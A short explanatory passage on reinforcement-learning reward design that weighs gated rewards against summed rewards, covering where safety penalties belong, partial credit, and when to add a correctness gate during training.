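Penalties that should apply to every answer belong outside the gate. If a safety penalty applies only when the answer is correct, a wrong answer is not penalized for being harmful. Verma's gated reward likewise does not penalize excessive searching when the answer is completely wrong.

A sum is also better when a partly successful answer is useful, such as an accurate but incomplete image caption, or when the model earns the main reward too rarely to receive the gated one. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task, the small model may have learned the format largely from groups whose answers all had the same correctness score. Gating the format point on correctness would have removed that signal. Developers can start such a task with a sum and add the gate once most groups contain several correct answers.
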